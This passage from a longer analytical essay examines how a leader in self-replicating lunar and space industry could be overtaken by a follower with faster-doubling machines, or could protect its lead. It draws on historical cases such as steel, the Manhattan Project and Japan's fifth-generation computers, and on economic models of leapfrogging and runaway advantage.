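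The leader then has to replace an industry of old machines. The easiest way is for its old factories to build factories of the new design instead of copying themselves. If they can do this as fast as they copied themselves, the 8 to 1 ratio falls to about 4 to 1 within two years and then stays there. The leader loses a factor of D1/D2, here 2, because its old factories build new ones only half as fast as the new ones copy themselves.

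The leader would be much worse off if its old factories could not build the new ones at all, perhaps because the new design needed an alloy they couldn't make. It would then have to send a new seed from Earth. If it landed one in year 5 and kept its old factories growing, the follower would still overtake it in the middle of year 8, only about five months later than if the leader had done nothing. The leader would need to land four new seeds to match the follower's four, and with 32 working factories to pay for them, it could probably afford to.

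### What could slow the leader down

A leader's delay in adopting new technology is usually explained by the money it has already spent on old equipment, as in the steel industry. In 1952 a works at Linz in Austria began making steel by blowing pure oxygen onto molten iron. This took about 40 minutes a batch, compared with eight hours or more in the open-hearth furnaces that most of the industry used. American companies, then the world's largest producers, kept building open-hearth furnaces through the 1950s. Japan's industry was expanding quickly and adopted the oxygen process much faster. By 1970 Japan made about four fifths of its steel that way, while the United States made about half. In 1980 Japan produced more steel than the United States for the first time.

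Japan also had cheaper labour, new coastal steelworks and fast-growing demand at home, so the furnaces explain only part of its success. The American companies had some good reasons to keep their old furnaces. An existing furnace is worth running until its running costs exceed the cost of building and running a new one, and the first oxygen furnaces were so small that many managers doubted the design would work at a larger scale. Building new furnaces of the old type is harder to defend.

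Old equipment should matter less in an industry that doubles every year. American steel output grew slowly, so furnaces from the 1950s remained a large part of the total for decades. If a replicating industry switched to building only machines of a new design, the old ones would be at most half of the total after one doubling and at most a sixteenth after four.

A leader's habits may last longer than its equipment. In 1990, Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark found that among early makers of machines for printing chips, the leading company in one generation usually lost its position in the next, even when the changes looked small. Kasper Instruments led the market in the early 1970s with machines that pressed the pattern against the wafer. It also made machines that held the two slightly apart, but they didn't work well. When Canon brought out a much better one, Kasper's engineers examined it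 and decided it was a copy of their own. They had missed how differently the parts worked together. A leader in space industry could make the same mistake if it examined a rival's furnaces and robots one by one and found nothing new.

The leader would almost certainly notice a later generation's faster growth, because an industry that doubled every six months would cover four times as much ground with solar panels after a year. By the time the leader worked out the cause, it would have lost one doubling of its lead.

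### When success makes a country slow to change

Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, proposed an economic reason why a leading country might turn down a better technology. Their model has two countries, Britain and America, which can make food or manufactured goods. Britain starts with more experience of manufacturing, so it makes the manufactured goods while America grows food. Britain's productivity keeps rising with practice, although each extra year of practice adds less. If people spend a share μ of their income on manufactured goods, then

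British wage ÷ American wage = μ/(1 − μ)

If μ is 0.6, British wages are 1.5 times as high as American ones.

Now somebody invents a technology that is better in the long run but worse for beginners. If a British worker makes 100 units with the old technology and would make 80 with the new one, a British factory that switched would lose a fifth of its output. An American factory could make the same 80 units per worker while paying wages a third lower, so its goods would be cheaper than Britain's. America therefore starts manufacturing with it, improves with practice and may eventually overtake Britain. Britain then has the lower wages and may lead again when the next technology arrives.

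British firms may foresee all this and still not switch. In the model, one firm's knowledge soon spreads to every other firm in the country but not abroad, so the first firm to switch would bear the whole loss but share the benefit with its competitors. Brezis and colleagues point out that a government could solve this by paying firms to adopt the new technology early.

Their main historical example is the Netherlands, which had Europe's most successful shipping, banking and trade in the early eighteenth century. It took little interest in cotton spinning, which the poorer English developed into a far bigger industry. Dutch output per person was about 50% higher than Britain's in 1700 but about 12% lower in 1820. Britain later lost most of its lead to the United States and Germany. According to *Innovation and catching-up* (Fagerberg and Godinho, 2003), both countries developed new ways of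 producing and did not rely on imitation alone.

The model has four conditions, and a self-replicating industry would meet only some of them.

| Condition | In a self-replicating industry |
|---|---|
| Wages are much lower in the lagging country | Matters little, because machines do most of the work |
| The new technology looks unproductive to experienced producers | Likely at first, because early seeds will have faults |
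| Experience with the old technology is of little use in the new one | Only partly true |
| The new technology is eventually much more productive | True if it doubles much faster |

On the third condition, a new way of refining metal might make much of the leader's knowledge of its old refinery useless. But the leader would still know how to keep gearboxes running in lunar dust, land cargo, and find a fault that starts in one machine and appears in another. A follower with a better refinery would have to learn all of this.

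The leader might also own its whole industry, unlike the many small firms in the model. With 1,024 factories, it could test the new technology in one, risk about a tenth of a percent of its capacity and keep everything it learned. A leader that sold lunar metal at a high price and had no rival in sight might still delay, for a different reason. Economists have found that a monopolist already earning good money from an old technology gains less from a new one than an outsider would. It may therefore try less hard to develop the new one when the outcome is uncertain.

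### A leap that failed

Brezis and colleagues wrote in 1993 that Japan might be overtaking the United States. Japanese output per person had risen from 18% of the American level in 1950 to 73% in 1979. But Japan's growth slowed sharply in the 1990s, and the country never caught up.

One of Japan's attempts to leapfrog had ended the year before the article came out. In 1982 the government began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would use many processors at once to reason in formal logic. It hoped to overtake the United States, and IBM in particular, instead of copying their machines. The project spent about $400 million and built several working computers, but few people wanted them. Ordinary computers had improved so fast that they could run the same kind of program about as well for much less money.

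The project was trying to catch a leader that kept improving, but the overtaking formula treats the leader's doubling time, D1, as fixed. If the leader in the first example cut its doubling time from 12 months to 8 in year 4 through ordinary improvement, the follower's machines, which double every six months, would gain only half a doubling a year and draw level in year 12 instead of year 8.

### Windows of opportunity

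Perez and Soete (1988), in *Catching up in technology*, explained why timing matters so much. When a technology is new, a newcomer needs scientific knowledge, much of which it can get from universities, but it doesn't need much experience because nobody has any. The first plants are often small as well. Later the leading firms gain experience and build bigger plants, which makes joining them much harder. Once the technology is mature, a newcomer can buy standard equipment and follow established methods, but it needs a lot of capital and has little room left to improve.

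Perez and Soete called the early period a window of opportunity for poorer countries. Many countries try to industrialise with mature technologies because these are the easiest to buy. According to a later paper published by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, relying on them is not enough to catch up.

By this reasoning, a follower should look for a generation of replicators that is just becoming possible and avoid buying the leader's old model unless it needs the practice. But Perez and Soete also thought that newcomers needed good infrastructure, which they often lack. On the Moon, the leader would already have landing pads, power lines and repair shops, and a new generation of machines could use them from the first day.

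### Who would have the faster machines first?

Forethought expects industry on Earth to speed up in three stages. AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines take over because they can copy themselves faster. A follower might reach one of these stages first. But Forethought also expects existing factories to switch to making robots before anyone needs to build new ones, which would favour whoever already had the most factories.

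The leader would also gain from practice. Forethought estimates that if robots improved with practice as fast as the whole economy does, their growth rate would double after their number had doubled about three times, so each doubling would take about 21% less time than the one before. A leader whose first doubling took a year would complete seven in just under four years, and the eighth would take only ten weeks. A follower that arrived in year 4 with machines that doubled every six months would grow more slowly than the leader from the start.

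This is only an extrapolation from industries such as chemicals and energy, and a lunar industry might slow for lack of imported parts. But the extrapolation suggests a follower can overtake the leader only if it has a design the leader would not have reached through practice, or if what the leader learns leaks quickly.

### Is it better to wait?

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, described a similar problem with starships, called the "incentive trap". If ships keep getting faster, people who leave much later may arrive before those who leave today. This gives everyone a reason to wait, so perhaps nobody ever goes.

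Kennedy showed that there is a best time to leave. Let τ be the length of the journey at today's speed and h the time in which the available speed doubles. Someone who waits for a time w and then leaves will arrive after

w + τ/2^(w/h)

Waiting for faster vehicles saves a lot of travel time at first, then progressively less. In *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel*, Heller (2017) calculated how long to wait for the earliest arrival. The record speed of vehicles, from an 1804 steam locomotive to the Voyager 1 probe, has doubled about every 15 years. If that continued, travellers facing a 100-year journey at current speeds should wait 33 years and would arrive 55 years from now. They should leave at once if the journey would take less than the doubling time divided by ln 2, or about 22 years. Kennedy had assumed much slower progress and calculated that travellers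 could reach Barnard's Star, six light-years away, no earlier than 712 years after 2006.

The same equation works for a seed factory if the journey time is replaced by the number of doublings the follower wants, multiplied by the doubling time of today's machines. Suppose today's machines double every year, and the best available doubling time halves every five years. A follower that wants to grow about a million-fold needs 20 doublings, which would take 20 years if it started now. It would finish soonest, 14.6 years from now, if it waited a little over seven years and started with machines that double every 4.3 months. If it only wanted to grow 100-fold, it should start now.

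But a starship's crew can't usually change engines on the way, whereas a factory can build its successor. A rival that started immediately would have about 160 factories by the time the follower that waited landed its first. If those factories could build the new machines as fast as they copied themselves, the rival would soon be about 60 times larger than the follower, even after the loss from conversion. Waiting therefore makes sense only if early factories are too expensive or could not build the later ones.

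Kennedy, quoted in Centauri Dreams, also suggested that a civilisation could spread out its launches. Some travellers would then find others already there to welcome them, and some would have newer technology following close behind. A follower could similarly land a cheap early seed and learn from it while developing a better one.

### The deadline

Overtaking is worth much less if it happens after the leader has filled the best places. The overtaking formula gives the number of doublings before the two sides meet, which also shows whether there would be enough room for that much growth. The table uses the mass, area and power demand of the 1980 NASA seed and assumes that the machines are 12% iron. The leader again has a four-year start and doubles every year.

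| Resource | Seeds it could support | Year in which the leader alone would use it up | Longest follower's doubling time that still overtakes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-lit ground on the Moon | about 90 | 6 or 7 | 3.2 months |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Moon | about 8 billion | 33 | 10.5 months |
| Iron in the asteroid belt | about 80 million billion | 56 | 11.1 months |

The figure for the best-lit ground comes from *The Peaks of Eternal Light* (Elvis, Milligan and Krolikowski, 2016), which estimates that ridges and crater rims with almost constant sunlight cover only about one square kilometre. The real strips are too narrow for a round factory, but raising the panels by ten metres on masts at the south pole gives an area of 200 by 500 metres with sunlight more than 90% of the time. The factories could also stand elsewhere and receive power by cable, so the first row is a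 rough guide to how soon the best ground would get crowded.

If the follower's machines double every six months, the two sides would fill this ground just after year 6. The leader would hold almost four fifths of it, even though the follower would have had better machines for two years. The follower could expand onto darker ground, but would need more panels or batteries for each factory. A leader might also occupy sites before it needed them.

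A follower in the asteroid belt would have much longer. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, put the belt's iron at about a billion billion tonnes. They warn that shortages arrive suddenly under exponential growth, because seven eighths of a resource is still unused three doublings before it runs out. If the space economy doubled every 20 years, as they assumed, that would give 60 years' warning. If it doubled every year, the warning would be three years, and a follower that needed five years to develop its next generation, starting then, would be too late.

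Governments are already competing for the sunlight and ice of the lunar south pole. NASA aims to land astronauts on the Moon in 2028 and China before 2030 (Newsweek, *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’*). China also wants a permanent settlement by 2040 (CNN, *This year could mark a space-race tipping point*, 2026). When China postponed its Chang'e 7 mission to the pole in 2026, NASA administrator Jared Isaacman was openly relieved and said that every month counted (Rochefort, *Course à la Lune*, 2026). Some of the best ground may therefore be taken before anyone has a working replicator of any generation.

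## What would make a lead hard to erode?

A leader that had occupied the best sites at the lunar south pole could still lose its lead if rivals copied its machines and replicated them elsewhere. Whether rivals could keep up depends on how fast the technology spreads compared with how fast the leader improves it. Researchers have modelled this for countries competing in AI, but not yet for space industry.

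### A model of leads that grow by themselves

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research institute RAND, modelled a leader and a follower whose AI systems can do all the work that people do. The model tracks three gaps between them: how good their technology is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it on. If investment responds slowly, a fourth gap covers other capital. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means that the two sides are level. The technology gap, Δx, changes at this rate:

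rate of change of Δx = φ + λx × Δx + β × Δz

Here φ is a head start that fades after 3 to 24 months. Δz is the gap in use, counted only up to what the hardware can support, and β measures how much the leader learns from using its technology more widely.

The term λx × Δx covers diffusion. If λx is negative, the follower closes the gap by copying. At −0.14 the gap halves every five years on a log scale, so a 16-fold advantage in technology would shrink to fourfold in five years and twofold in ten. If λx is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve faster than the follower can copy.

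A lead can grow even while the follower copies. Better technology encourages wider use, at a strength ρ, and wider use improves the technology. If hardware is plentiful, this loop widens the gap whenever

β × ρ > λx × λz

where λz is the rate at which the gap in use closes by itself. If λx and λz are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. Values of 0.3 for β and ρ give 0.09, so the leader pulls away. A replicating industry would have a similar loop, because more factories bring more experience and experience brings better factories.

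Nobody knows the right parameter values for AI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The two sides diverged in about 79% of the runs and converged in the rest. In about half of all runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. A longer head start led to larger gaps but hardly changed how often the two sides diverged.

These shares depend on the range Sytsma chose for λx, so they are not probabilities. Every run with a positive λx diverges, so drawing λx from between −0.30 and 0.50 is enough alone to make about five eighths of the runs diverge. The upper limit rests partly on a guess that the follower could not obtain a quarter of the leader's gain from automating AI research. Only 82 runs reached a 100-fold gap with a negative λx, nearly all because the leader spent its extra income on more hardware. Those runs may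 be the most relevant to a replicating industry, which grows by turning its output into more factories.

Sytsma also tested what would happen if others tried to hold the leader back once its income was five times the follower's, for example by restricting its supply of chips. The strongest measures prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases where λx was negative, but in only 12% where it was positive. Acting earlier raised the 12% to about 25%. Weaker measures also worked better when taken early, but if λx was negative, the strongest ones worked almost as well a little later. Rivals of a space industry would have a similar reason to act early, since they could cut off its chips only until it could make its own.

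The model leaves out alliances, wars and most trade. It also assumes that copying gets no easier as the gap widens. If copying did get easier, some of the runaway leads would level off at a large but finite size. Since the model describes AI economies, it doesn't account for building sites filling up or factories having to wait for parts from Earth.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In the Forethought study of whether one country could outgrow the world, Davidson considers growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger:

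output at time t = Y ÷ (1 − k × Y × t)

Y is the starting output, k is a constant and t is time. Output would become infinite when k × Y × t reached 1, so a country that starts with twice the output would reach that point in half the time. If the larger country would reach it in year 10 and the smaller in year 20, a lead of 2 to 1 at the start would grow to 11 to 1 by year 9. Real economies would run into physical limits before output became infinite.

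Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow like one large economy. A leader with 25% of world output would lose to the other 75% if they traded with one another, so a country or alliance would need more than half. The United States and its allies already have that much. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months.

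Davidson takes copying to be the most serious objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. He concludes that it probably could, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Even if its government banned profitable sales abroad, foreigners could still take apart any robot they got hold of. He thinks an American-led alliance might make this effort against authoritarian states by extending today's controls on chip exports. A small group that had seized power might also try. Members of an alliance might worry about the precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25.

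Space resources could make a temporary lead permanent. Followers can copy the leader's solar panels, but they cannot put their own where the leader's already are. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it can be captured only in space. According to the Forethought study, a country that claimed the solar system's resources while it had 90% of world output could stay dominant even after everyone else had the same technology. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that such a country could come to dominate others without fighting them or making them poorer.

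Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of these resources. The growth formula suggests that it could if it started early enough. If two industries doubled every year and one started four years earlier, it would claim 16 times as much of the free ground as the other, or 94% of the total. A larger economy helps much less, because with 60% of world output the leader might pay for only one and a half times as many seeds as everyone else together.

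The Outer Space Treaty bars countries from claiming territory in space, but Marcuzzi and Terzi point out that it has no means of enforcement. A 2015 US law lets Americans sell what they extract in space. The Artemis Accords, which 67 countries had signed by mid-2026, let operators set up "safety zones" around their equipment, and nobody has settled how large these may be. A leader whose factories doubled every year could keep extending its zones without formally claiming any land.

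### What protection costs the leader

Most ways of protecting a lead also slow the leader down. Suppose a measure cuts the leader's growth rate by a share s for T years and delays the follower by an extra E years. The leader's size relative to the follower then changes by a factor of

2^((E − s × T)/D)

If the doubling time D is one year, a measure that slows the leader's growth by 10% for ten years sets the leader back one doubling, or one year. The measure is worth having only if it delays the follower by more than that. If the leader keeps it up for 20 years, it has to delay the follower by more than two years.

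| Feature | What it blocks | What it leaves open | Main cost to the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret closure know-how | Copying from documents, and much of the use of captured machines | Recruitment and independent development | Slower learning |
| Knowledge split between sites | Reliance on one spy or recruit | Spying at several sites | Faults and dangers that nobody sees whole |
| Instructions kept off the machine | Capture and resale | Theft from the control centre | Factories stop when the link fails |
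| Production in one firm | Leaks through suppliers and competing sellers | Theft from the firm itself | Fewer outside ideas, and a government that depends on the firm |
| Remote sites | Capture and reverse engineering | Spying and recruitment on Earth | Transport and slow repairs |
| Very short doubling time | All copying, by making it come too late | Rivals that already have a comparable or faster design | Faults multiply before anyone notices them |

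### Keeping closure know-how secret

The Soviet atomic bomb suggests roughly how much perfect secrecy might lengthen a lead. Ord reports that spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet programme one to two years. Without spies, the American monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four. If an industry doubled every year, the extra time would raise the leader's advantage from 17-fold to between 34- and 68-fold.

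But outsiders could learn a lot about a lunar factory by watching it. They could work out its doubling time from photographs of its solar panels taken a year apart, and use the size of its pit to estimate how much soil it dug for each tonne of new machinery. Digging 45 tonnes would match the 1980 NASA team's calculation for a fully closed factory built from 18 elements. If the factory dug only five, that would suggest it still got its scarcer elements from Earth. The estimate would be less reliable if the factory also dug soil to make goods for sale.

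Launches would give better evidence of closure. Metzger expects hardware to keep arriving from Earth until the industry can make all its own parts, and outsiders know roughly how much each type of rocket can land. If 40 tonnes arrived in a year when the factory added 1,000 tonnes, it was importing at most about 4% of its new mass, unless it was also using up stocks. A fall to 2% would suggest the leader had learned to make something it used to import. The leader could disguise this by landing ballast, but that would be expensive.

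The leader's suppliers would know what was in its cargo. If the leader stopped buying ball bearings, they could guess that it now made its own. Unusual purchases also attract attention. Soviet intelligence had learned by February 1945 that the United States and Britain were buying uranium ore, and by the end of the Second World War the two countries controlled about 90% of the world's high-grade ore.

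Secrecy can reveal a project. Soviet scientists realised that the Americans must be working on a bomb when well-known physicists and chemists stopped publishing in journals. Ord dates this to 1940, although in the usual account the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed the missing publications in 1942.

Deleting even a small detail after publication can show rivals that it matters. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, which described much of the bomb project but left out the most sensitive details, so that scientists would know what they could discuss. One sentence mentioned reactor poisoning, in which a product of fission absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. Officials removed that sentence from the next edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line, noticed the deletion and realised that the problem was important.

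A leader would find it hardest to hide that its machine works, and that knowledge could persuade rivals to spend more. Ord compares a weapons programme to an auction in which even the losers pay, because a government that spends too little gets nothing for its money. Suppose a seed factory would be worth $1 trillion to a country that thinks it has a 10% chance of success. The country could justify spending up to $100 billion. If it then saw a rival's factory double and raised its estimate of its own chance to 80%, it could justify spending up to $800 billion.

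A follower that knew all this would still lack most of the leader's closure know-how. Keeping technical details secret can work. The physicist Leo Szilard, who campaigned for secrecy, persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had tested graphite that was not pure enough, and their programme relied instead on scarce heavy water from Norway. Fermi's results might have changed their minds, though cost also influenced their choice of heavy water.

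Publishing does not always help a rival. Soviet scientists overlooked a 1940 American article on neptunium, which decays into plutonium, until spies drew their attention to plutonium in 1943. The leader also doesn't control much of what a follower needs. Metzger and colleagues note that the 1980 NASA team called for a programme to develop the technologies a replicator would need, and that industry on Earth has since developed many of them for its own purposes.

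### How secrecy slows the leader

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and told few people, which made it hard to find help developing it. In 1941 Britain sent the United States a secret report on how to build a bomb. The head of the American programme filed it without showing it to his scientists, whom the results would have reached if Britain had published them. They heard about the results only after a physicist from the British programme flew over to ask why nobody had replied.

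People also work better when they know what they are working on. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that a group of young soldiers doing calculations at Los Alamos solved three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After they learned they were helping to build a bomb, they solved nine in three months. They also invented faster methods, so knowing the purpose may not account for the whole difference.

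If a leader publishes nothing, its rivals may stop publishing too. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a leading project that makes 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from what everyone publishes. If the others also became secretive, the project would lose most of its new ideas. Secrecy might also make it harder for the project to attract staff and investors, who like to join a project they know is ahead.

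Secrecy can also help a project move faster. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that secrecy let the project's managers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes without much concern for politics, though it also irritated scientists and forced the project to use remote sites and to recruit workers and buy supplies under false pretences. A company that did not have to explain each failed furnace to the public might take more risks and learn faster.

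A follower can avoid many of these burdens because it has less to hide. The United States built its main weapons laboratory in the desert, while the Soviet Union put its own in Moscow. Local children knew that people were making the atomic bomb there, and they gave directions to a physicist who had got lost on his way.

### Splitting knowledge between sites

If no site has all the know-how for the process, a single spy cannot steal it. Suppose a follower has an independent 50% chance of getting a spy into each of five sites. Its chance of getting all the know-how is about 97% if every site has all of it, but about 3% if each site has a different fifth.

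General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, divided it in this way. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) explains that he understood the scientists' work was only one of many critical parts of the project. But the Soviet Union had spies at several sites. Ord lists a machinist who worked on the bomb's explosive lenses, a radiation officer at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and a physicist in Canada who handed over uranium samples. Most of the parts still reached Moscow, and Soviet scientists could check one spy's report against another's.

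Splitting knowledge also nearly caused an accident. Workers at Oak Ridge did not know that water makes enriched uranium more dangerous by slowing neutrons, and they were preparing to store the uranium in ways that could have started a chain reaction. A visitor from Los Alamos noticed, and Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain the danger. A leader would therefore need at least a few people or AI systems that understood every site, and a follower would target them.

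### Keeping the instructions off the machine

A factory that takes its instructions by radio is much less useful to a captor or an unauthorised buyer. But a rival can still steal the instructions from the control centre, and keeping them together there undoes some of the benefit of splitting knowledge between sites.

If communication failures idled the factories 10% of the time, a leader that would have grown 1,024-fold in ten years would grow only 512-fold. A rival that could not copy the factories might therefore try to jam their signals. The leader could store routine instructions on site and send only the steps for building another factory, so that an outage would delay new copies but the existing furnaces would keep running.

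### Production in one firm

According to the Forethought study, a single company would probably have less trouble with copying than a country with several competing sellers, because the company can refuse any deal that would help a rival. Davidson also considers whether one company could outgrow the world. A company with $1 trillion of machinery and a nine-month lead in AI would have to double its machinery every month to overtake the world's $400 trillion. Davidson at first said he would bet against growth that fast soon after AI reached human level, but he later came to think it more plausible.

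A firm also learns faster if it makes more of what it uses. In *Total Nano Domination*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that a company with brilliant software still has to buy chips and electricity. While it keeps its methods secret, it cannot help its suppliers improve their products or make them cheaper. A firm whose machines made their own parts and power could improve the machines, parts and power supply together, and its lead would compound.

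SpaceX, which builds and launches its own Starlink satellites, has gained a large lead in this way without keeping its rocket landings very secret. In 2025 its rockets carried 94% of the mass the United States sent to orbit, according to Marcuzzi and Terzi. Its nearly 10,000 satellites also take up orbits and radio frequencies that later entrants would need.

This may also make the leader's government dependent on the firm. In 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Elon Musk responded by threatening to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station. Marcuzzi and Terzi compare the firm to Britain's East India Company, which politicians in the 1770s thought too important to let fail. They recommend that governments keep a second launch provider. But a second maker of seed factories would give spies and recruiters another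 target.

### Remote sites

Distance can protect a lead by keeping followers from reaching the leader's machines and taking them apart. The Moon is only about three days away, and a rival ready to land its own seed there could also reach the leader's. Mars offers more protection because the best launch opportunities come about every 26 months. A leader that doubled every year would grow about 4.5-fold while a rival waited from one opportunity to the next.

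The leader must cover the same distances to send vitamin parts or repair crews. Beyond the Moon, the signal delay would also force it to keep more instructions on the machines. Distance also does not protect the designers and files that stay on Earth.

Between the stars, distance could prevent capture for a very long time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that nothing can travel faster than light, so whoever started first could begin settling other systems before anyone could intercept them. If a probe left at 90% of the speed of light, even a radio signal sent ten years later would take 90 years to catch it, and the probe would by then be 90 light years from home.

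### Doubling faster than secrets leak

If an industry grows fast enough, its secrets leak too late to help rivals much. Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British bomb programmes leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. A leader that doubled every year would grow between 1.1- and 4-fold in that time, so a young lunar industry would still need other protection. One that doubled every month would grow between 4-fold and about 17 million-fold, if it did not run out of room first. Growth, however fast, does not protect a leader from a rival that has already developed a comparable seed and is about to land it.

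Very fast growth would also leave the leader little time to find its own mistakes. Suppose a design fault makes a bearing wear out after a year. By then, an industry that doubled every year would have two faulty factories for each one it started with, while one that doubled every month would have 4,096. All of them might need new bearings before the leader could make enough. To limit the damage, the leader could run a few factories well ahead of the rest as a test, or build two designs that were unlikely to fail in the same way.
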